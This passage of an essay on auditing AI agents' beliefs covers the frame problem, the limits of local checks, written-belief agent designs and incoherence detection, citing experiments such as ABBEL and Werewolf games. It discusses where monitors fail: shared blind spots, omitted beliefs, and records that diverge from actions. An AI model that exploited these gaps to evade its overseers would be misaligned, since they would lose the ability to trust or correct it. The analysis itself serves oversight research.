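Fodor's conclusion is about what a process can compute, but an overseer needs to know whether a local check can tell a good revision from a bad one. Fodor's conclusion does not imply that it can't, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, finding two factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right with one multiplication.

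An auditor also has more time and information than the agent had. The agent at the waterworks has to act within minutes, but an engineer who reviews its decision can take a week, dig up the pipe, and use facts discovered later. Step 4 of Fodor's argument is about time, so it constrains an auditor much less than it constrains an agent.

However, unlike the proposed answer in the factoring example, a belief revision usually doesn't contain everything needed to check it. Let E be the new evidence, H the claim in question, B all of the agent's other beliefs, and W the part of B inside the check's window. The agent's credence in H should be P(H | E, B), the probability of H given the evidence and everything else the agent believes. The check can at best compute P(H | E, W). The two agree if the beliefs outside the window make no further difference to H, but nothing inside the window can establish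 that, because showing that the omitted beliefs are irrelevant requires knowing what they are.

It is therefore much harder to show that the agent overlooked nothing than to show that it overlooked something. A single example, such as the roadworks over the pipe, is enough to establish an oversight. To rule out any oversight, an overseer has to rule out every other belief, and she can't do this by checking them one at a time. Suppose the agent knows that the tank's gauge is on the same power line as the street lights, and that the street lights went out last night. Neither fact alone is evidence about the water, but together they suggest that the gauge has failed. The overseer would therefore have to check combinations of beliefs, and a thousand beliefs form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

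Local checks can therefore find errors of relevance, but a revision that passes them may still be wrong. An overseer could partly get around this by picking 200 revisions at random and having each one investigated as widely as possible. If no errors were found, she could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1.5 percent of the agent's revisions were wrong. These investigations would not be local checks, but she would need only 200 of them. The calculation assumes that her investigators would recognise any error in the sample, but they could miss one if, for example, they too did not think of the street lights.

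The frame problem was partly an auditing problem from the start. According to the Stanford entry, the outstanding philosophical question is how the robot could ever determine that it had revised all the beliefs it should. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". An investigator who has run out of leads has no better rule than the robot for deciding when to stop looking.

Fodor's argument also can't be used against auditors alone, because the language model being audited is a computation too. If some models revise their beliefs well across a wide range of subjects, then a computation can handle relevance, and a second model with access to as much information could use the same ability to audit the first. If no model can do this, agents must be relying on shortcuts, and the auditor must find where those shortcuts fail. But a second model with similar training may use the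 same shortcuts and therefore approve the same mistakes.

### Heuristics and human limits

Many of Fodor's critics accept that the problem of relevance has no general solution but reply that nobody needs one. People use heuristics, rules of thumb that work most of the time, and they make mistakes. A chess novice has all the information needed to foresee the consequences of a move and still misses them. An account of rationality can allow for limited time and memory, so a robot that sometimes jumps to conclusions may be no worse than a person.

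The psychologist John Morton went further in *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on Fodor's book. He wrote that Fodor believed in the integrity of his own belief system, but that he, Morton, could not believe the same of his. If human beliefs do not form a coherent whole, no person meets the standard of perfect holistic updating, and an overseer who demanded it would have to reject every agent. She could reasonably ask instead whether the agent makes fewer serious mistakes than a competent person, but she would still have to find the mistakes to count them.

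Fodor answered that pointing to human limits leaves the original question open. A heuristic restricts the information that a process considers, and somebody or something still has to decide what to exclude. This answer matters more for auditing agents than for building them. A designer may be content with a heuristic that works 95 times in 100, but an auditor is interested in the other five cases, where the heuristic excluded the relevant belief. A checker that excludes the same information will pass all five. An overseer therefore has a reason to use checkers that search for relevant facts differently from the agent, even if they are no better at it on average.

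Other replies divide the work among specialised processes. Peter Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, tries to show that human thought could arise from specialised modules without an impossible amount of computing. He proposes, in part, that people judge explanations with principles they already use to interpret speech and assess testimony. In 2005, Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars applied global workspace theory to the frame problem. In this theory, many specialist processes run in parallel and compete to put information into a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. Each specialist can react if the information bears on its own subject, so no central process has to search everything. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, describes their approach as using attention to select what to ignore.

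If an agent worked this way, an overseer could record every broadcast and every reaction to it, then check whether each reaction was sensible. But when the robot loses its spoon, the specialist that tracks cutlery has failed to react, so the record contains no reaction for her to check.

### Sparse links and webs of beliefs

Quine's own examples give some support to local checks. He imagined experiences that would lead us to give up only our belief in the brick houses on Elm Street and a few closely related beliefs. Other changes would accommodate the same experiences, but people tend to disturb the system as little as possible. Quine's holism is thus compatible with revisions that are nearly always local in practice. If each belief has few links to others, as *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* predicts for efficient agents, a modest window will usually be wide enough to check a revision.

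Fodor raised an odd but serious objection to this kind of reasoning. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Most actions leave most things unchanged only if we describe the world with the right concepts, and it is hard to say what makes a concept right. Engineers can usually ignore this puzzle when they choose the concepts themselves, because they would leave out ones like "fridgeon". But a learned agent's concepts come from training. An overseer may think the agent's beliefs about the street lights and the gauge are barely related when they are closely linked inside the model, or the reverse.

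In the "webs of beliefs" account of what an agent is, an agent's beliefs are typically consistent with nearby beliefs but not necessarily with all the others, except perhaps in an ideally rational agent. Concepts supply many of these local constraints. When someone sees the front half of a cat come round a corner, the concept of a cat links that sight to an expectation about the back half. Oliver Richardson's probabilistic dependency graphs are one way to make this account mathematical, because they can represent conflicting beliefs, which a single probability distribution cannot. The account is still a sketch, and its supporters have not shown that such a web would settle into a good overall state rather than one that is merely hard to leave.

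On this view, we should expect agents to make global errors that local checks can miss, even though those checks would test the constraints that hold the beliefs together. Small mismatches between neighbouring beliefs, each too slight to fail a check, can add up along a chain until the beliefs at its two ends conflict.

Local constraints also do not show what caused a change in belief. Suppose a runner thinks she has a 36 percent chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4 percent chance if she doesn't. She thinks there is a 25 percent chance that she will train, so her credence in winning should be 12 percent (0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12). Now suppose her wish to win pushes this credence up to 28 percent. She can restore coherence by raising her credence that she will train to 75 percent, which may be harmless if it leads her to train. But if the wish pushes her credence in winning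 to 50 percent, she can restore coherence only by exaggerating her chance of winning if she trains, if she doesn't, or both. An overseer who saw only her final credences would find them coherent in both cases. The overseer would have to look at where the change began to discover that no evidence had prompted it.

### Whether learned models change the matter

The frame problem arose for programs that store facts as sentences and follow rules that people wrote. Much of its philosophical importance depends on the assumption that minds work in a similar way. Language models don't keep a list of sentences, and nobody writes rules to tell them what is relevant. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that self-attention draws more heavily on the tokens that are relevant in context, and that the model learns how to do this in training. A text of 10,000 tokens contains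 about 50 million pairs of tokens, which computers can compare quickly. A model can therefore let anything in the text it is reading bear on anything else there without taking too long, which gives a reason to doubt step 4 of Fodor's argument.

But an agent can have access to a fact without recognising that it is relevant, as the banana and mandolin examples showed. In the experiment by Krishna and colleagues, GPT-5.5 could identify which papers shared a clinical trial but failed to apply this when it weighed them. The Stanford entry also cites philosophers who argue that the frame problem extends to neural networks.

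Learning also does not guarantee that a model's answers come from a coherent system. Millière and Buckner discuss the model trained on Othello moves. When researchers change how its activations encode a square, its next moves change to fit the altered board. But further research suggests that the model has no single consistent method for working out the board. It seems to have learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined output is usually right. If a model revises its beliefs in a similar way, an auditor who tests its rules one at a time, as Zheng and colleagues did, will learn little about whether the rules work in combination. Othello is a small, closed world, though, and it is uncertain how far the finding extends to models that learn from ordinary text.

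Oka tested language models on the frame problem. In her prompt, the model acts as a city guide and gets ten facts about the city. For example, a car has broken down in the street, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, and mimosa is in bloom in a park. A user wants to go to the library, and the model must say which facts matter, which it can ignore, and what route to take. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the user also wants to catch a train to a museum, so the model has to revise its plan.

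Oka ran the prompt five times on each of 13 models and had GPT-4o score every answer out of 60 on six criteria, including adaptability and the selection of relevant information. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The nine small open models ranged from 0 to 28. Oka concludes that some closed models are beginning to give substantial answers to the problem.

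The scores are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o, one of the models under test, was the only rater, and Oka did not compare its scores with human judgements. She reports that Phi 3 and a compressed version gave answers with the same surface content, yet GPT-4o scored them 28 and 19. The prompt includes no map, so there is no best route to compare the answers with. The strongest models in the test date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might well do better.

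A higher score would not settle much, however, because Oka's prompt lists all the candidate facts and the model only has to sort them. Fodor's difficulty is that the relevant fact could be anywhere in what an agent knows. Even with the candidates listed, GPT-4o was inconsistent about one of them, treating flashing windows in a distant building as relevant in some runs and ignoring them in others. A harder test would place the decisive fact in a long history of unrelated work, never mention that it matters, and see whether the agent used it.

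Learned models might also change the matter because researchers can break their activations into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to reproduce a model's activations while using only a few of its many units at a time. Each unit may come to represent a pattern people can recognise, which researchers call a feature. One team found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, and when they forced it to stay active, the model would talk only about the bridge. If a model's states are combinations of such features, an auditor might hope to inspect the features one by one.

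Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether features undermine holism about word meaning in language models. On the holist view, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, which the model represents as distances in a high-dimensional space. On the rival view, the meaning of "king" is built from features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

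Grindrod finds the rival picture implausible. A set of parts can be enough to rebuild activations without the parts being units of meaning. If someone printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten strips, many strips could be used for several words, but they would reveal nothing about what the words mean. Actual features don't look like basic ingredients either. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest feature responds to forms of the verb "grow". Other features respond to references to air conditioning systems or to regulations for pilots. Larger autoencoders tend to produce even more specific features, so one for "blue square" may replace separate features for "blue" and "square". Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of relations as words, and that the holist picture still holds as long as the features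 can be counted.

This conclusion is about meaning, whereas Quine's and Fodor's argument against local checks is about evidence. Even if every feature had a fixed meaning of its own, whether the street lights are evidence about the water tank would still depend on how the gauge gets its power. Grindrod's examples do show a practical risk for auditors, though. An autoencoder trained to use few units can learn a feature for women's names that leaves out "Lily" because "Lily" has its own feature. An overseer who used the first feature to detect when a model was representing a woman would miss every Lily, and she could not tell this from the feature's label.

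## The case for agents that write their beliefs down

An overseer who has to infer an agent's beliefs from its answers or activations can't be sure she has found the ones that matter. Some researchers would avoid this problem by building agents that keep a written record of their beliefs, the reasons for them, and every change. People and programs could then search the whole record instead of checking only the few beliefs an overseer happened to find.

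### Recording the reason for each belief

The idea is older than language models. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which tracks the beliefs of a separate reasoning program. Whenever that program draws a conclusion, the system stores the reasons for it as a justification. A belief is "in" as long as at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise.

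The waterworks agent might have four beliefs:

| Belief | Justification |
|---|---|
| A. A technician serviced the pump this morning | Entry in the maintenance log |
| B. The pump is running | A, and no alarm |
| C. The valve is open | Sensor reading |
| D. Water is reaching the tank | B and C |

Suppose the agent learns that the log entry was about a different pump. The system marks A as out. B then loses its only justification and goes out too, and D follows for the same reason. C stays in because it never depended on the log. The agent now has no view on whether water is reaching the tank, which is different from believing that the tank is dry. If the agent also had a meter reading that showed the pump running, B would have a second justification, and both B and D would stay in.

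B also depends on the absence of an alarm. Doyle allowed justifications of this kind, so a new belief can remove an old one, which classical logic does not permit. If an alarm sounds, the system withdraws B and D. If the alarm turns out to be a drill, the system restores them, because it keeps withdrawn beliefs along with their justifications.

When beliefs contradict each other, the system traces their justifications back to the default assumptions behind them and withdraws one. The recorded justifications narrow down which assumptions could be at fault but do not determine which one the agent should give up.

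An overseer could check the table one row at a time, but she would also have to look for circular support across rows. If the only reason for B were D, and D still rested on B and C, each row might look reasonable although nothing independent supported the belief that the pump was running. Doyle's system therefore refused circular support, which a program can easily find once the reasons are recorded. A missing reason is harder to find because these justifications, like the premise links in written solutions, can't reveal a dependence that nobody recorded, such as the resignation case's assumption that the newsrooms worked separately.

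### Conditions on the whole set

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson asked what a rational revision must achieve, however a program carries it out. Their theory, called AGM after their initials, treats an agent's beliefs as a set that includes everything that follows logically from its members. As Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, explain, the theory distinguishes expansion, which adds a belief, from contraction, which removes one, and revision, which adds a belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. The conditions on a revision include these:

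- The revised set contains the new statement.
- The revised set is consistent, unless the new statement contradicts itself.
- The revised set contains nothing that does not follow from the old beliefs and the new statement together.
- If the new statement doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them.
- Logically equivalent new statements lead to the same revised set.

These conditions do not determine which belief the waterworks agent should give up when no water reaches the tank. They even allow the agent to respond to every conflict by forgetting everything except the new statement and its consequences.

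To choose sensibly, the agent needs a ranking of how reluctant it should be to give up each belief. Almeida and Casals note that the theory offers limited guidance on where this ranking should come from. Exact revision is also computationally intractable in the worst case, so large systems have to approximate it. AGM's conditions are global rather than local checks because they apply to the whole set of beliefs, yet a foolish revision can satisfy all of them. An overseer who could see every belief would still need a standard for judging which beliefs the evidence supports.

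### Acting on the written belief alone

Doyle's program and AGM both need beliefs in a form that logic can handle. Language models can keep their records in ordinary sentences, and some recent designs make the agent depend on them. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, started from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. In that theory, a belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything observed so far. An agent with an exact belief state could forget its history and still choose the best action. ABBEL replaces the distribution with a written description, and each of its steps uses the same language model twice:

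1. The model receives the task's instructions, its previous written belief, its last action and the result. It writes a new belief.
2. In a separate call, the model receives only the instructions and the new belief. It chooses an action.

In the word game Wordle, for example, the belief might be that the secret word has A as its third letter and contains no E. This design helps an auditor because the second call leaves out the history, so whatever the agent has learned during the task can affect its action only through the written belief.

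Lidayan and colleagues tested three models that had no special training for this on 40 cases of each of five tasks, including Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, and diagnosing a customer's faulty device. In many settings, the models did worse than when they could see their full history. Success fell by up to 50 percent for DeepSeek V3, 58 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the drop may be smaller for newer models.

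The researchers read the beliefs and found that omissions and errors often explained the losses. A model might wrongly write that the secret code had no repeated characters, or record a guess it had never made. The mistake then passed from each written belief to the next. Models corrected the mistake if a later observation contradicted it, but by then they might have wasted too many turns to win. With the full history, they could have detected the error sooner and worked out the correct belief from scratch.

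An overseer can find the first bad update with a check that compares the old belief, the new observation and the new belief. The same check would pass later updates that only inherit the error.

Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose the waterworks agent reads on Monday that roadworks have begun, sees no connection with its job, and leaves the notice out of its written belief. On Thursday the tank runs dry. Almost any checker would have accepted Monday's update as sensible summarising, and by Thursday the agent has lost the fact it needs. The holists' problem of relevance now arises earlier, when the agent must decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. An overseer who kept the full history could still recover the notice, but she would have to know to look for it.

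### Training for better beliefs

The designers respond by training agents on the quality of their beliefs as well as on the outcome. Lidayan and colleagues call their method belief grading. The model writes several alternative beliefs from the same starting point, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring beliefs more likely.

The first test was a combination lock game with three-character codes. The grader computed from the full history which characters were still possible in each position, and gave the belief 1 if it matched exactly and 0 otherwise. It stopped scoring a game after the first wrong belief, so that later updates were not marked down for an error carried over from earlier. With grading, written beliefs no longer hurt the agent's performance, at least in this game. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made an average of 9.7 wrong attempts per game with its full history,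 10.8 with written beliefs and ordinary training, and 9.0 with written beliefs and grading.

Outside such games, nobody can usually compute the right belief. For a task in which an agent asks a user questions and then writes a program, the researchers used a more general grader. It measured how well the model could reconstruct the user's latest answer from the old belief, the question and the new belief. Agents with the full history wrote programs that passed 51.9 percent of the tests, compared with 45.5 percent for agents with written beliefs. Grading the beliefs raised the latter figure to 47.9 percent. This grader addresses omissions by rewarding a belief for preserving information, but it doesn't test whether the agent gave that information the right weight. A belief that accurately recorded a reprint but counted it as a second source could still earn a high grade.

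ABBEL also doesn't require beliefs to show how certain the agent is. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write beliefs and another to act on them. The agent plays text adventure games, where it explores rooms and handles objects it can see only some of the time. The belief model writes short claims about things such as where the agent is, how the rooms connect and what the agent is carrying. It gives each claim one of seven labels, including "confirmed", "probable", "doubtful" and "unknown". A larger language model judges whether each update is consistent with the new observation and whether the claims match the true state of the game. These judgements form part of the belief model's reward.

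With a 4-billion-parameter base model, Agent-BRACE solved 79.3 percent of the games, compared with 74.0 percent for an agent trained to act on its full history. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it solved 72.8 percent, compared with 58.3 percent. When the researchers trained the belief model on success alone, without rewards for belief quality, the larger system fell to 60.8 percent but the smaller one only to 71.3 percent. Rewarding belief quality can therefore help a lot, though the benefit varied greatly between two similar models.

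The agents played better, but their labels were still unreliable. Singh and colleagues converted each label to a probability and computed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the truth, where true is 1 and false is 0. Lower scores are better, and the score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. The paper describes the labels as better than assigning every claim a probability of 0.5, but that would score 0.25, so the labels were worse. The conversion may explain part of the error, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of about zero, as if the agent had confidently denied the claim, but an auditor still could not read these labels as accurate credences.

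### Moving the update outside the model

In both of these systems a language model decides how far each belief should change. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, gave that job to a fixed formula. Their agents debate propositions such as "We should introduce compulsory voting". A language model breaks each incoming message into arguments for or against, and a model or a trained classifier scores the strength of each argument from 0 to 1. The program then computes:

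L = Σ pᵢ × ln(1 + sᵢ × wᵢ)

For argument i, pᵢ is +1 if the argument supports the proposition and −1 if it opposes it, sᵢ is its strength, and wᵢ is its weight. The researcher sets one weight for the arguments the agent starts with and another for those it hears later. L is the logarithm of the odds, so each supporting argument multiplies the odds by 1 + sᵢwᵢ and each opposing one divides them by that amount.

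Suppose an agent starts with two supporting arguments, each with a strength of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5. Its odds are 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, a credence of 0.66. If it then receives an opposing argument of strength 0.9, and new arguments have a weight of 1, the odds fall to 1.96 / 1.9 ≈ 1.03, a credence of 0.51. The program turns this result into an instruction about how strongly the language model should argue for its side. An auditor can trace every change in the agent's position to particular arguments and redo the calculation.

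The Belief Engine also has a rule against double counting. If a new argument is very similar to a stored one on the same side, only the stronger of the two counts. That makes sense in a debate, where repeating an argument adds nothing. In the resignation case, the rule could stop a reprint from counting twice, but it would probably also merge independent reports from two newsrooms, because they make the same claim. The agent would then stay at 0.5 when it should reach 0.9.

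*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to what the case needs, because its system checks where evidence came from. A language model proposes a change, and the system verifies the source before committing the change within a limit that depends on the evidence. If information about the source is missing or conflicting, the proposal goes to further verification before it can have a large lasting effect.

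A fixed formula makes the arithmetic easy to audit, but the difficult judgements come before it. In these systems, a language model largely determines what counts as an argument and how strong it is. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the work in the same way, with the model interpreting what the agent hears and a Bayesian rule changing the belief. If the model doesn't recognise that the roadworks are relevant, the rule can't take them into account.

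Yang and colleagues also applied their formula to the recorded discussions of 2,495 people to test whether the arguments each person received predicted their final opinion. Four hundred of them had moved against the evidence the system extracted. Either the record lacked what changed their minds, or the system had misread it.

It is also unclear whether the recorded beliefs are the language model's own. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' positions follow the formula by design, and they leave open how a language model would revise its own beliefs. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) treats this separation as an advantage, because a program outside the agents can keep the official beliefs and nobody has to trust the probabilities that agents report. But an audit of the official beliefs then checks that program, and it covers the language model only so far as the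 model acts on those beliefs.

A complete log of changes does not show that the changes were right. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) built a belief store in which an agent can say "I was wrong" only if the log contains a matching revision. Every admission in the tests met this condition, as the design guaranteed. Yet when users tried to correct a very small Qwen model's beliefs, the system accepted 44 percent of the true corrections and 15 percent of the false ones, and each accepted false correction left a valid log entry.

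### Auditing a belief before acting on it

An agent that writes its beliefs down can check them itself before it acts. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model first answers a question in four reasoning styles, such as starting from assumptions or starting from evidence. The system picks two answers whose reasoning differs in structure. An auditor that relies on the same model checks each step for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. The model rewrites only the faulty steps, and the auditor checks again, for up to 10 rounds. The agent then acts on the better of the two results and stores it in memory.

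In one example, the question is how many seats an arena has. The model reasons that similar arenas have 3,500 to 4,000 seats and settles on 3,700. The auditor flags this as unjustified and requires a sentence from a source that gives the number.

Yuan and colleagues tested the system with Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They detected no faults in 81.4 percent of the system's reasoning, compared with 24.9 percent for ordinary chain of thought. But they scored both with the same auditing procedure that the system uses to correct itself, so any faults the procedure can't recognise weren't counted. The share of answers that were exactly right rose much less, from 38.3 to 43.7 percent. Removing the repair stage reduced the share of reasoning without detected faults to 33.7 percent but didn't make the answers less accurate, with 44.0 percent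 exactly right.

This applies step-by-step checking to written beliefs and shares that approach's strengths and limits. It also treats the chain of thought as the agent's belief, which is safe only if the text reflects what produced the answer.

### Whether the agent uses its record

A record may be accurate and complete and still have little to do with what the agent does. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a nine-player version of Werewolf. Three players are secretly werewolves, and the other six, the good side, try to identify them and vote them out. All the players were copies of one DeepSeek model.

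A separate program tracked the probabilities each player assigned to the others' roles. After a claim, a vote or a death, it changed the log odds by the product of the event's weight, the direction in which it pointed, and the credibility of its source. Agents in one condition saw a summary of these beliefs, which they were free to ignore, and agents in the other did not. Each condition had 200 games, with matched random starting points. The good side won 20.5 percent of games without the summary and 39.0 percent with it.

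The agents' actions matched the top suspect in the record only 20.7 percent of the time, so it is not clear that they won by acting on their beliefs. This figure includes the werewolves, who have good reason not to vote against teammates even when the record correctly identifies them. In a separate set of games where only the good side saw the beliefs, the match was 37.0 percent.

Counting exact matches also leaves out subtler effects of the record, such as making an agent more cautious. The witch, a player on the good side, can poison someone once she is suspicious enough. Without the beliefs, she tried this in 29 games and poisoned a player on her own side 22 times. With them, she tried it in 11 games and poisoned a player on her own side 4 times.

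Other results are hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that the beliefs helped by informing the players who saw them. The good side won 25.3 percent of games when only its own players saw the beliefs, but 31.3 percent when only the werewolves did. Gao and colleagues therefore leave the cause unresolved. An auditor who saw only the beliefs and the win rate would have had a convincing but possibly false explanation of why the agents played better.

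Telling agents more firmly to follow their beliefs did not help. In 80 games per condition, a stronger instruction raised the match between beliefs and actions from 25.0 to 28.0 percent, while the good side's win rate fell from 41.2 to 36.2 percent, a difference well within chance. The researchers suggest that the top suspect was often barely ahead of the next, so an agent might be right to rely on something else. A low match doesn't by itself show bad judgement, but it does mean the record leaves out much of what decided the action. Actions can also differ in this way from beliefs that researchers decode from activations.

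Designers can narrow the gap by controlling what the acting model receives. Agent-BRACE trains its two models together so that the acting model learns to use the beliefs. But the acting model also receives the newest observation, which may affect an action without entering the record. ABBEL avoids this by giving the acting model only the instructions and the written belief.

Even ABBEL's record contains only what the agent has learned during the task. The model's general knowledge remains in its weights, and that knowledge determines how the agent acts on its written beliefs. The waterworks agent might record that the tank is dry and that roadworks began on Monday. Whether it sends someone to inspect the pipe depends on whether it connects digging with burst pipes, and an overseer could not tell from the record in advance whether it would make that connection.

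## When local checks can vouch for the whole

An overseer who has all of an agent's credences in writing still needs to know whether they fit together, and she may only be able to check a few at a time. Whether these partial checks are enough depends on how the credences are linked.

### Three credences that cannot all be right

Three councillors, A, B and C, will each vote yes or no on a plan. An agent has a credence of 0.5 that each of them will vote yes. It has also read three articles, each about the rivalry between two of the councillors, and now has a credence of 0.8 for each pair that the two will vote differently. For A and B, its credences are:

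| | B votes yes | B votes no |
|---|---|---|
| A votes yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A votes no | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The tables for the other two pairs look the same. In each one, the four numbers sum to 1 and every row and column sums to 0.5. The tables also agree wherever they overlap. For example, B has a 0.5 chance of voting yes in both the table with A and the table with C. An overseer who checks one pair at a time finds nothing wrong.

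But with three councillors and only two options, at least two must vote the same way, so the probabilities of agreement for the three pairs must sum to at least 1. The agent's credence in agreement is 0.2 for each pair, which gives a sum of 0.6. No probability distribution fits these credences, and a gambler could use them to make a Dutch book. The agent would sell for 20p a bet that pays £1 if A and B agree, and would sell the same bet on each of the other two pairs. The gambler pays 60p for all three bets and collects at least £1 however the councillors vote.

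The three credences are incoherent only in combination. If A and B differ with probability 0.8, and so do B and C, then both pairs differ with probability at least 0.6. Whenever both pairs differ, A and C vote the same way. Given the first two credences, the agent's credence that A and C differ can therefore be at most 0.4, but it is 0.8. The agent could restore coherence by lowering any one of the three credences to 0.4, or by lowering all three to two thirds. The right choice depends on what else it knows about the councillors.

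### Chains and loops

The trouble comes from the third table, which closes a loop. If the agent had only the tables for A with B and for B with C, an overseer could always combine them:

P(A, B, C) = P(A, B) × P(B, C) / P(B)

For the case where A and C vote yes and B votes no, this gives 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.32. The eight results sum to 1 and reproduce both tables. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) describes this as gluing distributions together where they overlap. The formula assumes that once B's vote is known, A's vote gives no further information about C's. That may be false, but the overseer only has to show that at least one distribution fits both tables.

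In 1962 the Soviet mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev worked out when gluing always succeeds. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) restates his theorem along with a matching 1983 result about databases, apparently found independently. If the sets of questions covered by the tables form an acyclic structure, and every two tables agree on the questions they share, then some joint distribution fits all the tables. If the sets form a loop, tables can agree wherever they overlap and still fit no joint distribution.

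Here, "acyclic" means that the overseer can order the parts so that each part's overlap with everything before it lies inside a single earlier part. She can then build the joint distribution by adding one part at a time, as *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) shows. The councillors' tables fail this condition because the table for A and C overlaps the earlier tables in both A and C, and no earlier table contains both. A joint distribution can still exist when the parts form a loop. If the agent thought that each pair would differ with probability 0.6, its credences in agreement would sum to 1.2 and a distribution would fit.

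*How We Picture Bayesian Agents* predicts sparse links, but an overseer can rely on pairwise checks to guarantee coherence only if those links contain no loops. Sparse links can still form a loop. Each councillor here has only two links, and three links are enough to make a loop.

She can also deal with a loop by using wider windows. A single eight-row table for all three councillors reveals the fault. For a loop of four councillors, A to B to C to D and back to A, she could use one window for A, B and C and another for A, C and D. The two windows overlap in A and C and form an acyclic structure. Enough widening always works, but a window on k yes-or-no questions has 2^k rows, so ten questions need 1,024 rows and thirty need more than a billion.

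In general, no window smaller than the whole is safe either. *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026) considers the case where the parts are all the groups that leave out at least one question. Even then, the parts can agree wherever they overlap but have no joint distribution, a fact that was pivotal in Vorob'ev's proof. An overseer with 100 questions could check every set of 99 and still miss the incoherence. The theorem shows only that such credences are possible, so real agents may rarely have them.

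Even when the tables the overseer has form no loops, the guarantee covers only those tables. If the agent also has a credence about A and C that she hasn't found, there is a loop she can't see.

The same distinction between chains and loops applies to updating. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method called message passing, which updates the credence for each question using only messages from the questions linked to it. A message from A to B summarises all the evidence that has reached A from anywhere except B. If the links form a tree, each piece of evidence can reach each question by only one route, and the final credences exactly match those that Bayes' rule would give for the whole set of questions.

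On a loop, evidence can return to where it started. Suppose A, B and C always have the same answer, the agent starts at 0.5 on each, and a report multiplies the odds of A by 9. The credence should now be 0.9. But A passes the factor of 9 to B, B passes it to C, and C passes it back to A, which multiplies its odds by 9 again. The credence climbs towards 1 although there was only one report, much as it did in the resignation case when a reprint counted as a second report. Checking any one message would reveal no mistake, because each question correctly passes on what it received. Programmers often use the method on loops anyway because the answers tend to be close, but there is no general guarantee that they will be.

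### What it costs to check everything

Instead of using local checks, the overseer could have a computer test the whole set. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies how hard this is. One of its examples has a credence of 0.8 in A, 0.3 in B, and 0.6 in "if A then B", which counts as true unless A is true and B is false. These credences are inconsistent because the probability that A is true and B is false is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the credence in the conditional can be at most 0.5.

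Two questions have only four combinations of answers. With n questions there are 2^n, so 300 questions have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. A clever method might avoid going through them all, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a solution quickly, but a fast way of finding solutions would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

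The problem stays NP-complete even if every statement involves at most two questions. Computers can quickly test whether such statements are consistent when they are held with certainty, so the uncertainty makes the problem hard. The proof uses the problem of colouring a map with three colours, which is like scheduling meetings in three time slots. Suppose a council has three slots, and two meetings conflict if someone has to attend both. For each meeting and each slot, an agent has a credence of 1/3 that the meeting is in that slot. It is certain that no meeting is in two slots and that no two conflicting meetings share one. These credences are coherent only if a workable timetable exists. Four meetings that all conflict with one another cannot fit into the three slots, although any three of them can. With hundreds of meetings and many conflicts, it can be very hard to tell whether a workable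 timetable exists.

Proving that credences are coherent differs in an important way from proving that they are not. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that any coherent set of m credences fits some distribution that gives non-zero probability to at most m + 1 combinations of answers. An agent with 100 coherent credences could therefore give an overseer a list of at most 101 scenarios with their probabilities. For each statement, the overseer would add up the probabilities of the scenarios in which it is true and compare the total with the agent's credence. In the timetable case, three scenarios are enough. The agent gives one workable timetable, makes two more by rotating the slots, and assigns each of the three a probability of 1/3.

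Proving incoherence means showing that no probability distribution fits the agent's credences. A Dutch book would show this, and one always exists for an incoherent set. It needs at most one bet for each credence, so the list of bets is short, but the overseer also has to confirm that the bets lose the agent money in every possible scenario. For the councillors, she can check all eight scenarios. For 300 questions, she would have to confirm that the agent loses in every one of 2^300 scenarios, which is as hard as the original problem. No known type of proof of incoherence is always short, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

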